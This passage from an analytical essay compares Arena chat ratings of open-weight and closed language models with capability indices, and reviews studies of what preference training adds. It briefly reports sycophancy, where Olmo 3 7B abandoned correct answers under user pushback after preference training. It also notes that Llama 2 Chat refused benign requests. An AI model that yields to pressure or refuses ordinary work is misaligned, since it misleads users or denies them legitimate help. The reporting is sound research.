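If each unit of capability adds a points to a model's rating, each unit of preference training adds b points, and developers usually do d more units of preference training per unit of capability, then a plot of ratings against benchmark scores has a slope of a + b·d instead of a. With invented values of a = 3, b = 2 and d = 1, each unit of capability seems to add 5 points, although it adds only 3 by itself. The remainder, which is the part of the rating that benchmark scores don't predict, contains only b·u, where u is how much more preference training a developer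 did than is usual for a model that capable. Open-weight developers could do much less preference training than closed ones and still show a remainder of zero, as long as they did the usual amount for their models' capability. Experiments that give one base model different kinds of preference training avoid this problem, but they can't be run on the finished models in a public ranking.

### The lag in capability

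Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models tested on it, and success on hard benchmarks is stronger evidence of general capability than success on easy ones. Like Arena ratings, index scores have no maximum and their absolute values are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

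Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled benchmark scores. Requiring a higher score outright would lengthen the lag to six months. The average gap in the index was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimates, for January 2023 to October 2025, were a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

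*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer count, using Artificial Analysis's index instead. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Raschka dates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to 4 November, which removes the earlier doubt about whether the model is open-weight. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

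A lag grows daily until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and Arena had listed it for web development 12 days earlier. Part of the lag is therefore the time Moonshot waited before publishing the weights.

Both indices may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) made a similar argument in February. Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, put the gap at a steady six months or so and expected open models to stay closest in coding, where public code and automatic checks provide plenty of training material. The large gap in web development doesn't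 fit that forecast, but people who vote on a web page also respond to its design, which automatic checks of the code don't measure.

### The lag in chat

In chat, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, has 1,488 points, still below the 1,503 of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. That put the lag at 301 days by 3 December, more than three times Raschka's figure.

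However, the two figures describe different open-weight models. By late October, Arena had added Kimi K3.1 Pro to its web development and agent rankings but not to its chat ranking, where Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight entry a month later. Comparing the same model on both scales gives a smaller difference.

| Kimi K3's lag | When its weights came out (27 July) | On 3 December |
|---|---|---|
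| Capability (Artificial Analysis index) | 95 days | 224 days |
| Chat (Text Arena) | 172 days | 301 days |

Only the 95-day figure comes from Raschka. The others follow from the release dates, assuming that ratings in July were about the same as in November. On this comparison, Kimi K3 is 77 days further behind in chat than in capability.

Even that 77-day gap doesn't prove a deficit in preference alignment. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, leads Raschka's chart but is a point below Claude Opus 4.6 in chat, so the same reasoning would put it ten months behind in chat.

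Lags are misleading when scores hardly rise, because a lag is roughly the gap divided by the speed of progress. The best closed rating in chat rose by less than 3 points a month between late February and late November. On the Artificial Analysis index, the closed lead grew by 31 points in the 93 days before 3 December, about 10 a month. If Kimi K3 gained 16 points in chat, or barely two percentage points in the share of votes, it would draw level with Claude Fable 5 and its lag would fall from 301 days to 177.

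Chat ratings used to rise much faster than they do now. Chen and colleagues calculate that the average model in Arena's battles of August 2024 would score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, a gain of about 220 rating points in fifteen months. This figure describes average models, not the leaders. At that rate, a lag of the same number of months meant a larger gap in chat ratings than it does now.

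### What a point of capability earns

An alternative to comparing dates is to estimate how many rating points the capability gap should produce. This requires a value for *a*, and successive versions of Claude Opus give a rough estimate. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed Claude Opus 4.1 at 1,446 points in chat in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 has 57 more rating points and scores 10.6 points higher on Epoch's index, a ratio of about 5.4 rating points per index point. At that rate, Epoch's 8-point capability gap would correspond to about 43 rating points, which is most of the 49-point chat gap of March 2026 and more than the present gap of 39.

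But the estimate drops to zero for the period since February, because Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 but no more popular in chat. A difference in capability would then explain none of the present gap. The first estimate also has the flaw described above, because Anthropic presumably improved its preference training between the two versions of Opus, so 5.4 is the combined slope, a + b·d.

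Voters still notice some improvements. Gemini 4 Carbon is about 40 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which dates from November 2025 and ranks just below Kimi K3. Google's models kept rising in chat while Anthropic's stood still, even though an Anthropic model leads on capability. Gemini 4 Carbon is 25 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in chat but scores no higher on the Artificial Analysis index, so the gap between these two closed models must come from something other than capability as the index measures it. Kimi K3 trails the most capable closed model, as opposed to the most popular one, by only 14 points, or 48% of votes to 52%.

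Whether the open-weight Kimi K3 appears to have a deficit in preference alignment also depends on which closed developer it is compared with, even when capability is similar. No closed model matched its index score until 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 must therefore score lower than Kimi K3 on capability, yet it is 15 points ahead in chat, which suggests a deficit for Moonshot. However, every OpenAI model trails Kimi K3 in chat, including GPT-5.5, which is at least as capable on the index.

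### Models ranked out of order

Arena's chat ranking of 22 November 2026 places several models above more capable ones. A March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o ranks 101st, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting ranks 113th. Epoch didn't score that version of GPT-4o, but it gave the November 2024 version an index score of 129, compared with 150 for GPT-5. At 5.4 rating points per index point, GPT-5 should be more than 100 rating points ahead.

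The actual difference is probably small, since ratings fall by about one point per place over the first 73 places, and twelve places may therefore amount to about twelve points. ChatGPT-4o's rating comes largely from old votes, although Chen and colleagues found that choices between unchanged models held steady in 2024. Surprisingly, such a large gain in capability brought no improvement in chat ratings.

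One possible reason is that reasoning models are trained to get the final answer right, not to be pleasant to read. *RSI Arena*, discussed below, found that reasoning at length before a short answer can raise a model's benchmark scores but lose it votes because the answer is short. This can't fully explain GPT-5's rank, because GPT-5 Chat ranks even lower, at 126th. Openness can't explain the difference between ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5 either, because both are closed products of the same company.

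The second anomaly is that Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B ranks 84th, ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, which ranks 108th. Epoch scored GPT-5.2 at 153.7 but hadn't scored Gemma 4 31B. A model with 31 billion parameters is unlikely to be more capable than GPT-5.2, since even Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from the same month scored only 151.6. Google seems to have given an open-weight model much of what makes its closed models popular in conversation.

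OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is far below both, at 227th. It came out eight months before Gemma 4, so age may explain part of the difference. But Kimi K2, released a month before gpt-oss-120b, has almost the same index score (140.6 against 140.8) and ranks 142nd. All three models are open-weight, and age and capability can explain little of the gap between Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. That leaves how their developers trained them, including what they trained them for.

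Style control may have lowered gpt-oss-120b's position as well. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the model ranked 37th of 116 in votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and fell to 56th after an adjustment for formatting. French voters apparently liked its heavy formatting.

Google's closed models show the same kind of reversal on Compar:IA. In July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 5th and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15th, although Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 15 points higher on Epoch's index. With style control, they ranked 12th and 27th.

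### Open and closed models of equal capability

Anomalies are easy to pick selectively, so a fairer check is to compare the chat ranks of models that Epoch scored within a narrow range. The table has thirteen models with index scores between 144 and 148, each shown again with its highest-ranked entry.

| Model | Weights | Capability index | Chat rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Open | 146.6 | 73 |
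| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 147.2 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 144.7 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 146.7 | 95 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 144.6 | 104 |
| o3 | Closed | 147.3 | 119 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 145.6 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 146.5 | 131 |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed | 144.9 | 134 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 147.4 | 160 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Open | 145.8 | 173 |
| o4-mini | Closed | 146.9 | 185 |
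| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 145.6 | 187 |

The median rank is 123 for the five open-weight models and between 119 and 134 for the eight closed ones. These ranks show no sign that people prefer closed models to open-weight models of the same capability. Ranks differ much more by developer. Both Anthropic models are near the top, and all three OpenAI models are in the lower two thirds, with the two small ones last.

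The comparison is limited because it covers only thirteen models and each index score is uncertain by several points. The open-weight models are also about four months newer on average, because open-weight developers reach a given capability later. Those developers had more time to learn what voters like, so the result doesn't show that they were equally good at preference training on any given date. All thirteen models are also well behind the current leaders, and Anthropic or Google may have pulled ahead in preference training since these models were released.

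### Do benchmarks predict human ratings?

The most extensive comparison of benchmarks with human ratings is now dated, because it tested models from 2023. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) ran four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat on 160 benchmarks. More than 2,000 paid annotators also compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale, in 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations.

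Scores on most benchmarks rose and fell with the human ratings. The exceptions included safety and resistance to harmful or dishonest prompts, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings. The researchers also predicted each model's human ratings closely from its benchmark scores, using a relationship fitted on the other three models.

Four models are too few to support much of this. They differ mainly in size, so almost any two measures that improve with size will correlate. Three underlying dimensions capture all the correlations, as they must with only four models, and the researchers interpreted the largest as general ability. More importantly for the gap between open and closed models, Meta trained all four with the same recipe, so preference training hardly varied. The study is therefore evidence about *a* in the equation, but not about *b*.

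Zilinskas and colleagues come closest to a current test that covers models from many developers. They ranked 116 models by French votes and compared that ranking with results on benchmarks that involve no voting. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the models fell in the same order on both, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated.

| Compared with the French ranking | Models in common | Rank correlation |
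|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.38 |
| LMArena's chat ranking without style control | 49 | 0.79 |

A correlation of 0.72 is close to typical for two benchmarks. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, or 0.68 between pairs from different categories. Human votes therefore track general capability about as well as a typical benchmark does.

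The French ranking has a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch's capability index, so capability accounts for roughly half of the variation in French ranks (0.72² ≈ 0.5). The other half can't simply be credited to preference alignment, because even another voting platform's ranking accounts for only about 63% of the variation. The two platforms differ in language, voters and prompts, and both rankings contain random error. Adjusting the French ranking for formatting moved its correlation with Epoch's index from 0.72 to 0.70, which is well within the margin of error.

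*RSI Arena* (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.73 between benchmark progress and human ratings, for ten models trained by AI agents. Competition mathematics was an exception, with correlations of 0.10 for one contest and −0.30 for another, though with ten models only correlations above about 0.65 are distinguishable from chance. The median length of a model's answers predicted its rating slightly better than the benchmarks did, at 0.78. Because both correlations are high and there are only ten models, the data can't show whether voters rewarded capability or longer answers.

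These correlations provide little evidence about the gap at the top, because they cover models ranging from weak to strong, and capability is bound to matter across such a range. Capability varies much less among the leading models, so other differences have more influence on their order.

### One factor or two

The evidence could mean that a single general factor drives performance, so that better models do better at everything, including pleasing voters, and preference alignment is mostly a by-product of capability. It could also mean that pleasing voters is partly a distinct skill, which a developer has to work on separately.

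The same question arises with benchmark scores, even without human votes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the combinations of benchmarks that explain the most variation between models. The first combination gave positive weight to every benchmark and explained about half of the variation. The second explained much less and was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to be strong at agent tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, hence the "Claudiness" in the title.

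The article offers two explanations for why the first factor dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The author considers the second factor weak evidence for the contingent world, since it matches what Anthropic is known to prioritise.

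Chat votes correlate with capability at about 0.7, which strongly supports a general factor. But a single factor can't explain why GPT-5 ranks below ChatGPT-4o, or why Google leads in chat with a model that doesn't lead on capability. The votes most likely reflect a large general factor plus a smaller one that depends on what each developer trains for. Besides preference training, the smaller factor could include tone, the choice of reasoning setting or private testing. So far it distinguishes OpenAI from Google and Anthropic much better than it distinguishes open-weight models from closed ones.

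If Arena adds Kimi K3.1 Pro to its chat ranking, the result could test whether capability determines chat ratings. By Raschka's count, the model is as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, which has 1,502 points in chat, so it should score about the same if capability is the deciding factor. A rating near Kimi K3's 1,488 would suggest that Moonshot improved capability without improving what chat voters respond to, though it would take several thousand votes to establish a 14-point difference.

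## What preference training adds to a fixed base model

Two assistants built on the same base model start with the same knowledge from pretraining. If people prefer one, the cause must be a difference in post-training or serving. Such comparisons remove most of the difference in capability, so they are the best evidence of how many votes a model gains from preference training. The available evidence comes from older and mostly smaller models.

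### InstructGPT

Preference training became a standard part of post-training after OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from the GPT-3 base model in three sizes. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for a training set of 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each prompt in a set of 33,000. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT.

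The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, InstructGPT won by a wide margin. The last column of the table uses Arena's formula to convert InstructGPT's win rates into rating differences.

| Opponent of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT | InstructGPT's wins | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|
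| GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) | about 300 points |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% (± 4) | about 155 points |
| GPT-3 trained on example answers | 73% (± 2) | about 175 points |

The comparison with untuned GPT-3 is the famous one, but it reveals little about today's gap, because nobody offers a bare base model as a chatbot. The last row is more useful. Both models in it had learned from example answers, and only InstructGPT had preference training on top. (Ouyang and colleagues rank the model trained on examples above the prompted one. These win rates alone would put the two about level, and the margins of error allow either.)

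Contractors who had supplied the training data and contractors who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, which suggests that InstructGPT had not simply learned the first group's personal tastes. The test prompts came from customers who were using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

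Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training, and raters liked the model no less. InstructGPT's popularity therefore didn't depend on higher benchmark scores, but style wasn't the only reason for it. When a task required using only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

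### A thousand examples, or three

A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues argued in *LIMA* (2023) that most of this training might be unnecessary. According to their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which format to use with people. They trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 example answers, 750 of them from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used no preference data. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts.

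People judged LIMA's answer at least as good as its opponent's in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. These figures include ties, so people strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. DaVinci003 lost to LIMA more often than it won despite its preference training, which the researchers found striking. But it was built on a different base model, and LIMA's base, LLaMA, may have been better pretrained. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of preference training, because the only opponent that shared LIMA's base, a version of Alpaca, was trained on 52,000 examples and no preferences. LIMA beat it, which suggests that choosing examples well matters more than having many of them.

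In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted base models without changing their parameters. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three example answers before every user prompt, 1,011 tokens in all. The example answers restate the question in a friendly way, list numbered points and end with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

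| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

For Llama 2 7B, the prompt closed about nine tenths of the gap between the base model and Meta's preference-trained chat version. On the larger model, the prompt did slightly better than Meta's chat version, perhaps partly because Llama 2 Chat was overcautious and refused requests such as suggesting a twist for a murder mystery. The last row doesn't show the effect of preference training, because Mistral tuned its version only on examples.

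Lin and colleagues also looked at which words the tuning had changed. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model picked. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words such as "However" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals.

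This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it appears, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking!", a base model will usually go on to answer. In a 300-token answer, the remaining 8% is still about 23 tokens, and these changes are concentrated near the start, where they determine what kind of text follows. Tuning that changes few tokens can therefore have a large effect on what people prefer.

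Later tests were less favourable to both methods. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared URIAL with developers' tuned versions on MT-bench. URIAL scored competitively on the first question of a conversation but matched the tuned version for only two base models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did much worse on the follow-up question, perhaps because none of its examples includes one. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples each of a particular task. The task examples worked far better for school mathematics and questions that need several steps of reasoning, so a model evidently learns more than a format from them. Lin and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and agent work might still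 require tuning.

The hypothesis survives in a narrower form. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the program needed to get a given performance from a model. For SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, much shorter programs could reach the same strong performance after post-training. On this view, much of the ability is already in the base model but is hard to reach. Voters type a question and read the reply, so an ability that takes elaborate prompting doesn't win votes.

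### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, stage by stage

AI2 publishes its models after each stage of post-training, so readers can see what the preference stage changes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. It trained them on example answers to about 940,000 prompts, then on some 350,000 preference pairs with direct preference optimisation, and finally with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied the same three stages to AI2's own base model.

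| Test | Tülu 3 70B: examples | + preferences | + reinforcement learning | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct: examples | + preferences | + reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
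| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

AlpacaEval 2 is the only chat test in the table. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is the percentage of wins after an adjustment for length. The preference stage raised this score far more than any other, by 23 percentage points for Tülu 3 70B and 28 for Olmo. Smaller and larger versions made similar gains. Under Arena's formula, the gains from the preference stage convert to between 140 and 220 points across five models, similar to InstructGPT's 175, although the judge here was a language model rather than a person.

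The preference stage also improved most of the checkable scores, unlike in InstructGPT. Olmo gained 12 points on MATH, and its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 8.2 to 23.3. This is probably because of how AI2 made the preference pairs. For nearly half of Olmo's 260,000 pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, wrote the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the two. For most of the other pairs, AI2 used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. Training on a contrast between a strong and a weak model teaches capability as well as what people like, so even on a fixed base, the gain from a preference stage is not purely a gain in preference alignment. The stage can also reduce capability, as it did for the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which lost 3.5 points on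 MATH.

One of AI2's failed experiments separates the two effects better. For an early Olmo 3 7B, the team replaced its older preference data with pairs from newer, stronger models and a better judge. The AlpacaEval score rose from 35.2 to 47.5, but the average over nine tests barely changed (55.5 before, 55.4 after) because scores on reasoning and following precise instructions fell. The new data made the model more pleasing to a judge but no more capable overall. The average improved only after the team deliberately made the rejected answers worse.

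The last stage, reinforcement learning, can undo some of the gain in chat. During this stage, Olmo 3.1 32B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 23.3 to 57.9, while its AlpacaEval score fell by 10 percentage points. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B model only on precise instructions, its score on instructions rose but its chat score fell. Adding general chat prompts, with a judge model to score the answers, prevented the drop in chat score.

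Preference data also affects the length of a model's answers. In AI2's unfiltered pairs, the chosen answer was often hundreds of tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on such pairs become wordy. For chat prompts, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered some mathematics scores, but the staff who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise one.

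Preference training can also add habits that nobody intended. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before the preference stage and 32% after it. The training pairs contain no obvious examples of this behaviour, but the chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, which gives way to users far more often than Qwen3 0.6B, the source of the rejected answers. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers brought the rate down to 0.6%. In the official Tülu 3 8B, which learned from different pairs, the rate fell slightly at the preference stage. The problem therefore comes from the choice of data rather than from preference training as such.

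### Same-base pairs on the Text Arena

Arena's voters have judged several assistants that share a base model. The ranks in the table are from 22 November 2026. The only rating in the table that comes from Arena is the 1,280 for Gemma 2 9B with SimPO. The others are estimates based on the ratings of models with nearby ranks, such as gpt-oss-20b (278th, 1,317) and Mistral Small (319th, 1,274).

| Shared base | Original developer's assistant | Alternative version | Estimated difference |
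|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B IT: 324th, about 1,268 | With SimPO: 314th, 1,280 | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct: 296th, about 1,303 | Athene V2: 281st, about 1,315 | +12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct: 300th, about 1,298 | Nemotron 70B: 298th, about 1,300 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct: 300th, about 1,298 | Tülu 3 70B: 311th, about 1,284 | −14 |

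If each rating has an interval of 5 points either way, the difference between two ratings is uncertain by about 7 points, plus some estimation error. The differences of 12 and 14 points are probably real, but the 2-point difference could easily be zero.

The Gemma pair gives the cleanest comparison. SimPO, a method related to direct preference optimisation that needs no reference model, was applied to Google's finished assistant, so the 12 points measure only the effect of an extra round of preference training. Nvidia's Nemotron also started from a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, as Lambert and colleagues note. Athene V2 probably did too, since Nexusflow's model card, *Athene-V2-Chat-72B*, specifies the same chat template as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

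Tülu 3 replaces all of Meta's post-training with a published recipe and comes within about 14 points of Meta's assistant at this size. Because all of the post-training differs, the gap can't be attributed to preference training alone. GPT-4o wrote many of Tülu 3's example answers, so the comparison also reflects a closed model's training. At 8 billion parameters, however, Tülu 3 ranks three places above Meta's assistant.

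Human votes and AlpacaEval give very different results for Nemotron and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In Lambert and colleagues' AlpacaEval tests, Llama scored 33.4%, Tülu 3 70B 49.8% and Nemotron 66.1%. Nemotron's lead over Llama would equal about 235 rating points, but the two are practically level on Arena. Style control explains some of this difference, because Arena removes the effect of formatting and AlpacaEval adjusts only for length. The judge model probably also rewarded qualities that people care less about. The 140 to 220 points that AlpacaEval implies for a preference stage are therefore likely to be too high for human voters. A judge model did get the order right for Athene V2 and Qwen2.5-72B, which score 0.716 and 0.668 in AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*.

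Olmo has the largest difference within a family, at roughly 50 points. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct ranks 257th, while Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which reasons at length before it answers, ranks 312th. Yet Think is the more capable model, scoring 78.1 on AIME 2025 against 57.9 for Instruct. An earlier Think model, with less reinforcement learning, ranks 290th. Further training on mostly checkable tasks seems to have made Olmo better at those tasks and less popular with voters. All three models went through preference training, but AI2 chose the preference pairs for Instruct with conversation and brevity in mind. AlpacaEval scores again differ from the human votes, with Think ahead of Instruct by 69.1 to 59.8.

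### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with open weights and announced an Arena rating of 1,417, which put it second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison noticed only after publishing *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Meta's announcement attributed the rating to a different model, "an experimental chat version" that nobody could download.

Meta had tuned the experimental version for what it called "conversationality". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, this may have meant detailed, well-structured answers with clear formatting. With style control switched on, the model fell from second place to fifth, with a rating of 1,307. That is 110 points below its rating without style control, but the two ratings come from separate fits, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of style. LMArena's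 adjustment for emoji and tone, described earlier, lowered it further. Presentation and warmth therefore explain part of the model's success, but it still did very well to rank fifth with style control.

LMArena responded on 8 April in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that anyone could read the answers. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It promised to change its policies and add the downloadable version to the ranking.

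The released version was in 32nd place by 11 April, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AiNews reported that it ranked behind several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said the released model "has no tuning for that at all", presumably meaning tuning for Arena, not preference training in general.

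Today's ranking allows a rough estimate of the difference in points. The released Maverick is 260th, with a rating of about 1,330, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 95th, at around 1,445. If the experimental version was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tuning may have added as much as 100 points. The true figure is probably lower, because the experimental version earned its second place without style control and Google has since updated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Luck may also have helped, since Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private variants on Arena before the launch. Meta hasn't disclosed how the two versions differ, so a special system prompt or training on example answers could account for some of the gain.

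### How these effects compare with 39 points

| Difference between versions | Judges | Size in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training after example answers, InstructGPT | Contractors | About 175 |
| Preference training after example answers, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | A model | 140 to 220 |
| Further training of a finished assistant, SimPO, Athene V2 and Nemotron | Arena voters | 2 to 12 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, Instruct compared with Think | Arena voters | About 50 |
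| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental compared with released | Arena voters | Up to about 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon compared with Kimi K3 | Arena voters | 39 |

In chat, the gain from having preference training at all is several times the present gap. But the developers of both Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3 almost certainly use it, so the gap can't come from one side lacking it. An additional round of preference training on a finished assistant is a closer parallel, and the best of the three examples gained about a third of 39 points. A large laboratory might achieve more, because outsiders ran those rounds without the private feedback that a company with many users can collect.

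Maverick is the only case here of a large company tuning one model in two ways, and the two versions may have differed by more than 39 points. Meta released the less popular version, so the open-weight model again scored lower because of a release decision rather than a lack of skill.

All these figures come from models well below today's leaders. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the most recent model with published training stages, ranks 257th. Preference training may add fewer points to a stronger model, since most of its answers are already clear and complete. But it could also matter more, because voters choosing between two correct answers have little besides tone, length and emphasis to go on. To settle this, Arena's voters would need to judge two versions of a current model that differ only in their preference data.

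## Feedback data and copying from closed models

Developers of closed models may have better preference data than developers of open-weight ones, since they tend to have more users and more money to pay experts. Such an advantage may not last, because anyone who can use a closed model can train another model on its answers.

### Where preference data comes from

A company with a chat product collects feedback as people use it. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask for another try or give up, and in some products they occasionally choose the better of two answers. This feedback is cheap and plentiful, though training on it can reward flattery. Companies also pay people, including specialists, to compare answers.

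Few companies publish how much preference data they have. InstructGPT's 33,000 sets of four to nine ranked answers contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, since four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. Touvron, Martin and colleagues reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that Meta had gathered a larger collection for its open-weight model, over 1.4 million human comparisons, but Meta kept the data private.

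Developers without that kind of budget mostly use other models as judges. The public dataset *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 scored every answer. AI2 also relied mostly on models rather than people for the preference pairs behind Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. In an online textbook on preference training, Lambert estimates that a comparison costs from about one dollar to more than ten when a person makes it, and less than a cent when a model does. At those prices, 1.4 million comparisons would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million with people, and under $14,000 with a model.

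Several developers of open-weight models, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, also have large products of their own. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all run chat services. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Xiaomi's data from its devices and ByteDance's from its video apps are at least as good as Apple's or Google's. But data on how people use phones and videos doesn't show which of two answers they prefer.

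An open-weight model can also be popular without its developer learning much from how people use it. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, according to Mozilla. When another company hosts the model, that company sees the conversations and the developer usually doesn't. The developer of a closed model gets much more of this feedback.

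It is unclear how much these differences matter. Lambert wrote in February that extra computing power, purchased data and user data seemed to give the closed laboratories only "relatively fine margins", but this was a passing remark about performance in general. More specifically, Mozilla reports that Moonshot concedes Kimi K3 still trails in conversational polish. But Kimi K3 is only 14 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in chat.

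### How one model learns from another

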